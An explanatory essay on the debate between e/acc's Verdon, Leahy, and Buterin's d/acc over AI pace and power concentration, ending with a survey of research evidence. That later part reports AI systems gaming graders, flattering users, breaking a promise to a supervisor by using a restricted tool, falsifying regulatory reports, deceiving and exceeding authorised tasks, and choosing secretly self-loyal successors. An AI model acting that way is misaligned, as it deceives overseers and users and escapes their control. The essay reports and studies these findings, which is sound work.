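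The method for destroying the universe relies on the possibility that empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy space could form and expand at almost the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Nobody knows how to start one, but if somebody found a cheap way, a single user could kill everyone. Anyone who would suppress that discovery accepts that some technologies should be banned, which leaves the question of whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to be one of them. The F-16 example raises the same problem on a smaller scale for Verdon's support of open-source AI, since few people want every government and militia to have the plans for a fighter jet.

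Verdon stressed the danger of over-regulation and of institutions that can no longer adapt, and he questioned Leahy about what should be done instead. Mowshowitz, reviewing the debate in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, thought these were excellent questions and that many of them lacked good answers. Verdon put one of them to his Twitter audience the day after the debate came out, asking who would keep a central AI authority in check. In his view, safety advocates object to concentrated power only until they and their friends hold it.

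Verdon supported this with COVID-19, which he said came from a laboratory doing research in the name of safety. Scientists still disagree about where the virus came from. If he is right, his example is a good reason to distrust experts who promise to handle something dangerous, but it is an equally good reason to restrict the research. Verdon told the same audience that experiments of this kind are nearly "all downside", which is what Leahy thinks about building superintelligence.

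Mowshowitz mainly criticized Verdon for switching between two positions. Verdon would make a modest claim, such as that markets and open competition are undervalued, then a far stronger one, and return to the modest claim when Leahy objected. Both debaters called this "bait and switch". Mowshowitz liked Verdon when he kept to the modest claims, and found his picture of how the world works remarkably close to Leahy's and his own. He also noticed Verdon briefly admit to valuing things other than growth and free energy for their own sake. If so, the gap in values that Yudkowsky had described two months earlier was narrower than it looked.

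The goodwill didn't last. Leahy had said during the debate that peaceful competition depends on a state willing to use force against people who break the rules. Verdon later treated this on Twitter as a call for violence. Mowshowitz checked the transcript and found an ordinary statement of the social contract, with no threat in it, though he thought Leahy had been unwise to put it so bluntly.

### Buterin's alternative

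Technologists on both sides respected Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, though he was not an AI safety researcher. His essay "My techno-optimism" appeared on 27 November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology had made life enormously better and that delaying it does great harm. But he thought AI was unlike earlier inventions because it could become more intelligent than humans and replace us as the dominant species.

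Vitalik Buterin called his proposal d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without handing power to a central authority. His examples include better vaccines and air filters against pandemics, secure software against hackers, and tools that let ordinary users correct false claims online. He thought people would have to choose these technologies deliberately, because he didn't expect profit alone to select them.

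Buterin argued that when attack is easy, people need a powerful ruler to protect them from each other, and that ruler may become a tyrant. This problem troubles both camps. Easy defence removes the need for such a ruler, and he gave the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people govern themselves. Better defences would therefore reduce the danger from reckless individuals and weaken the case for the central control that Verdon fears.

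Buterin presented d/acc as compatible with both movements. An e/acc supporter could see it as a more selective form of acceleration, and an effective altruist would recognise "differential technology development", the older idea of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz called d/acc a promising way forward. Verdon also shares much of it. He told his Twitter audience that he wanted open-source models, no register of powerful chips and no government back doors in hardware, so that citizens with their own AI could resist manipulation by the state. He and Buterin disagree about whether anyone should choose which technologies are developed first, and debated this in person in 2026.

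The main difficulty for d/acc is that defence and attack often use the same tools. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Attackers choose the time and method and can usually try again after a failure, while a defender may not survive the first mistake. A defence that stops human hackers also might not stop a superintelligence. Buterin proposed to address this last problem by keeping people closely involved in what AI does and eventually connecting human brains to computers. This is close to Verdon's hope that humans will combine with AI.

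### Insults and the two-camp picture

By early 2024 both sides had become abusive. E/acc supporters had called their opponents terrorists and cultists. Leahy told Verdon to his face that "Beff is evil", and Mowshowitz described Verdon's Twitter persona as a raging liar and troll. Verdon had defended the tone in an interview with Lex Fridman, which Lavoipierre quotes. "You get rewarded for polarisation," he said, and he claimed that e/acc was polarising the industry so that the two sides could talk and find the best position between them. The Leahy debate counts against this claim, because the long conversation produced some agreement and the quarrel in the posts that followed undid it.

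Some safety supporters worried about their own side too. In the comments on *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, one reader feared the fight would damage the community's judgement and future AI policy, and suggested publicly correcting bad arguments against e/acc as well as for it. Another thought Leahy's combative manner was hurting his cause.

Citation Needed criticized both movements for assuming that extremely powerful AI was close, which left little attention for people whom AI was already harming, such as the poorly paid workers who label its training data. It also argued that both movements could justify whatever their wealthy members wanted to do. The second charge is unfair to effective altruists who live modestly and give away much of their income, as the article partly concedes. The first identifies a real gap in the argument between Verdon and his critics, although powerful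 AI could be close even if talking about it benefits the companies that build it.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) makes a more general case against sorting people into camps. It mostly discusses a different division, between researchers who study present harms such as discrimination and those who study the control of future AI, and it mentions e/acc and d/acc as two of many groups that fit neither side. The disagreements it lists include whether open-source models are dangerous, how much control individuals should have over AI, and whether anyone can change the direction of technology. A person's answer to one of these questions often doesn't predict their answer to another. Verdon, for instance, fears the concentration of power in large AI companies, as do many researchers who study present harms.

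Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting people into camps makes conflicts worse, because it removes those who could explain each side to the other. They recommend testing disputed claims where possible and want more "surprising validators", people who openly agree with an opponent or criticise their own group. Mowshowitz was one when he praised Verdon's questions. Some choices would still have two sides, such as whether a government should impose a moratorium, but these steps may make it easier to see who would support one and why.

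The labels can fit people badly. Haodong Mo, a software engineer in Queensland, told Lavoipierre that every day of delay in building transformative AI allows thousands of people to die, which is almost exactly Andreessen's argument. But he won't call himself e/acc, and he left the movement's main chat rooms after someone there promoted an anti-Semitic conspiracy theory.

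## Where the two sides part and what the evidence shows

### Slowing AI without concentrating power

Verdon and Buterin both fear that a few companies or governments will control advanced AI, but they disagree about whether faster development makes that more likely. They debated this in March 2026 in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), an episode of the a16z crypto show, a podcast from Andreessen's venture capital firm. According to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin called concentrated power over AI a danger to all of civilisation and proposed d/acc as the safeguard. Verdon answered that the best antidote to monopoly is to accelerate technology broadly.

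Buterin conceded a good deal about timing. The news site Coinlive reported that he does not oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task, but thinks it would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four. He said that a four-year delay would be worthwhile and a four-hundred-year delay unacceptable. He also doubted that humanity can choose the eight-year path. That doubt helps Verdon's case, because a safer schedule is of little use if nobody can keep to it. Verdon made his own concession four months later, when he told Hsu that he no longer favoured pure decentralisation.

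They still disagree about what to build now. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres, Buterin replied that engineers and policymakers should work on an emergency "pause button" instead of slowing AI straight away. In a January 2025 essay, he had described a version in which industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a fresh authorisation every week. Each authorisation would cover every chip in the world, so the bodies couldn't keep a favoured country's chips running while shutting off its rivals'. Buterin thought such a button could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

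This design addresses part of Verdon's objection to central control, since nobody could use the button to get ahead. But three organisations would still hold a veto over a whole industry and could threaten to use it. A government that secretly made chips without the lock would also gain from everyone else's pause. And Verdon opposes government back doors in hardware, even if they affect everyone equally.

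Verdon's remedy works only if newcomers can keep up with the leaders, which is difficult when the largest models cost so much to train. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told 80,000 Hours that a handful of companies might each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, leaving about ten "minds" to decide almost everything. Like Verdon, Kokotajlo fears that power will become concentrated, but he expects the race itself to cause this.

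Some ways of slowing down would make the problem worse. By October 2026 the leading AI companies had backed a coordinated slowdown. Sam (2026), a critic of those companies and not an accelerationist, points out in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* that this would require collusion that would normally be improper. Such an agreement looks a lot like the cartel Verdon predicted, unless outsiders write and enforce its terms.

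The nearest precedent is probably the control of nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks on nuclear material in more than 180 countries and has not become a world government. But the treaty behind its inspections let five countries keep their weapons, and four others have them today. This suggests that states can restrain a dangerous technology without a world government, but that the countries already ahead may keep their lead.

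People who worry about AI also disagree about when to pause. In November 2026 Kokotajlo discussed the question with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo said that unless somebody substantially slows the AI companies, people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one without needing more chips or much new data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both thought the difference fairly small, and they agreed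 that even a 20% chance would justify a serious plan and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty later.

Erdil's position is consistent, because a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion isn't a 20% chance of catastrophe. It is also close to Buterin's, since both would prepare the means to stop without stopping yet. Both have the weakness Buterin admitted. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2040*, which sets out his group's recommendations, "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend".

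The question of timing may be settled soon. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. If that happens and progress does not speed up much with the same number of chips, Erdil will have been right and the case for an urgent pause will be weaker. The question of power needs a practical trial, in which governments could test whether inspectors, without learning the owner's secrets or gaining the power to switch a data centre off, can confirm that it has stopped training a large model. If they can't, Verdon's fears about enforcement will be much harder to dismiss.

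### What competition selects for

Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how reassuring it is that today's AI systems mostly seem nice. Verdon finds it very reassuring, because he expects customers to shape AI as people shaped dogs by breeding them. His critics reply that selection favours the traits people can see, and a system that looks helpful may not be.

Selection already happens when companies train AI. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) compares this with the market, where a customer gives the next job to the AI agent that completed the last one and a platform cuts off an agent that breaks a rule. In each case, whether the agent continues depends on its own actions. The result depends on how often each action earns a reward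 in each situation, regardless of who gives the reward or why. If a scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task, finishing always earns a reward, even when the agent should have refused.

The studies below examined training inside laboratories, while Verdon's claim is about markets, and none was designed to test e/acc. They can still show what selection does to an AI model when the selector sees only part of its behaviour.

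One risk is that selection spreads traits nobody asked for. Evolutionary biologists describe this with the Price equation, which has Fisher's theorem as a special case. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, then

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w is fitness, z is the trait, w̄ is average fitness and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. Suppose that half of a model's answers have a fitness of 1.2 and half have 1.0, and that 30% of the better answers flatter the user but only 10% of the others do. The covariance is 0.01 and average fitness is 1.1, so one round of selection raises flattery from 20% to about 20.9% of answers, although nobody rewarded it.

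*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces this effect in a small artificial model. The reward depended only on the quality of the model's actions, but a separate trait became more common when it tended to accompany high-quality actions and less common when it tended to accompany low-quality ones. A trait that none of the model's actions displayed could not spread.

The same process can remove bad behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar equation from population genetics to a full-sized training programme. The equation uses how common a behaviour is before RL begins and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. After fitting one constant to a single run, the researchers predicted reward gains across 318 runs, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. They could also predict whether a given misbehaviour would grow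 or shrink under different rewards. This partly supports Verdon's case, since honesty should spread if buyers really do reward it, but buyers can only reward what they notice.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a model that might learn to please its grader instead of doing what its developers want, which they call reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

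The researchers therefore set the two aims against each other. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, textbooks and papers about what different authorities prefer. For one copy, the grader liked a certain style of computer code and the developers liked its opposite. For the other copy they swapped the preferences. Then they measured

grader gap = rate(grader likes the style, developers don't) − rate(developers like it, grader doesn't)

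where each rate is how often that copy uses the style. If the first copy used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that merely picked up the style from reading about it so often would show no gap, because both copies read about it. The researchers put the preferences into training documents and not into the prompt because a capable model might recognise a prompt as a test.

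The researchers applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a single RL run aimed only at capability, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the researchers set other authorities against each other, such as users against developers, the gap changed comparatively little. So the training had made the model more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

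The most striking result came from a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it. A late snapshot of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late snapshot had broken its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so they had not taught it to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

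The researchers tested the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to cheat. The model's grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version, which is good evidence that the method measures something real.

It is less clear how widely the result applies. The o3 snapshots had no safety training, unlike the models that companies sell. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. The difference could be because Olmo 3 probably went through much less RL than o3, or because of some peculiarity of OpenAI's training.

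If the effect is common, it weakens Verdon's comparison with dogs. Customers are graders too, so a system that has learned to satisfy whoever scores it will serve them well when they can check its work, as with code that either runs or doesn't, but may serve them badly when they can't.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training could make AI models rely more on shortcuts. The paper introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks, such as seeking reward. One might expect varied training to help instead, since a model that practises many kinds of task should find it harder to rely on shortcuts.

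Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training, split evenly among different kinds of task. With 10 kinds, a habit that helps with only one of them gets 100 rounds of practice, and with 500 kinds it gets two. Reward-seeking, the strategy of working out what the grader rewards, gets 1,000 rounds either way. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it starts out very rare.

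Nobody has yet shown that this happens in a large commercial model. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of one training run, and did not compare runs with more and less varied training. The prediction still complicates the e/acc argument from variation. Although variety among competitors provides more to select from, varied tests can reward a general talent for passing tests.

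The best-known recent case of a company rejecting its own model supports both sides. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

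An e/acc supporter can reasonably say that OpenAI behaved as Verdon expected a company to, by withholding an unreliable product that would have damaged its reputation. A safety researcher can answer that one of the world's leading developers had trained a more deceptive model, and that it was mainly the company's own judgement that kept the model from the public. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its caution caused only a short delay. The harder test will come when a company has to either release a model that failed a safety check or lose its lead.

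Researchers could get better evidence by following many AI products on the market for several years and comparing each product's growth with its results on independent tests of honesty and harm to third parties. Verdon would be right if the safer products consistently won customers without regulation, and his critics would be right if products gained customers by hiding their failures or shifting harm onto others.

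### Whether warnings make AI worse

Researchers can test one version of Verdon's charge that people obsessed with AI doom make it more likely. Language models learn from text that includes novels about murderous computers and papers about how AI might deceive its makers. A model trained on many such descriptions may behave like the AIs in them. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

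*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled experiment on whether the way training text portrays AI affects a model's behavior. The researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by commercial standards. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AIs behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

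The researchers then described a situation to each model and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly to its own. Some questions closely matched the invented documents, while others covered situations for which the researchers had written none. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

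| Training text | Questions matching the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

This gives Verdon some support. Removing discussion of AI made the model choose better on both kinds of question, so what people write about AI seems to affect how AI behaves. But the filter also removed ordinary news, technical writing and science fiction, 9.3% of the main training data in all. Warnings from AI safety researchers can only be a small part of that, and nobody can tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from removing them.

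Adding stories about misbehaving AIs had a much smaller effect, six points on the matching questions and none on the others. These stories show an AI choosing the bad action and give its reasons, so they aren't quite warnings, which typically explain why the action would be terrible.

After further training of the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model that had read extra stories about misbehaving AIs now chose the misaligned action less often than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But they did get a lasting increase in misaligned choices when they added the stories in other ways. The benefit of good examples was more dependable. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned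 action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text.

A related experiment from 2025 suggests that the documents a model is trained on affect what it learns from its own misbehaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on training tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. According to the summary in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad. Ordinary safety training made the models behave well in conversation, but they still misbehaved when carrying out tasks on their own.

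These findings support Verdon's mechanism better than his advice. If frightening text makes a model worse, its developers can leave that text out of the training data or outweigh it with good examples, and people can still read the warnings. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last 10% of the model's basic training, which lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points.

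A more direct test would use real writing by AI safety researchers, in the proportion found online, and compare it with fiction and ordinary news. It would also use a much larger model with full safety training, and measure what the model does when acting on its own as well as which of two answers it picks. This still wouldn't test Verdon's claim that warnings inspired people to found AI companies, because no experiment on training data can show what those founders would otherwise have done.
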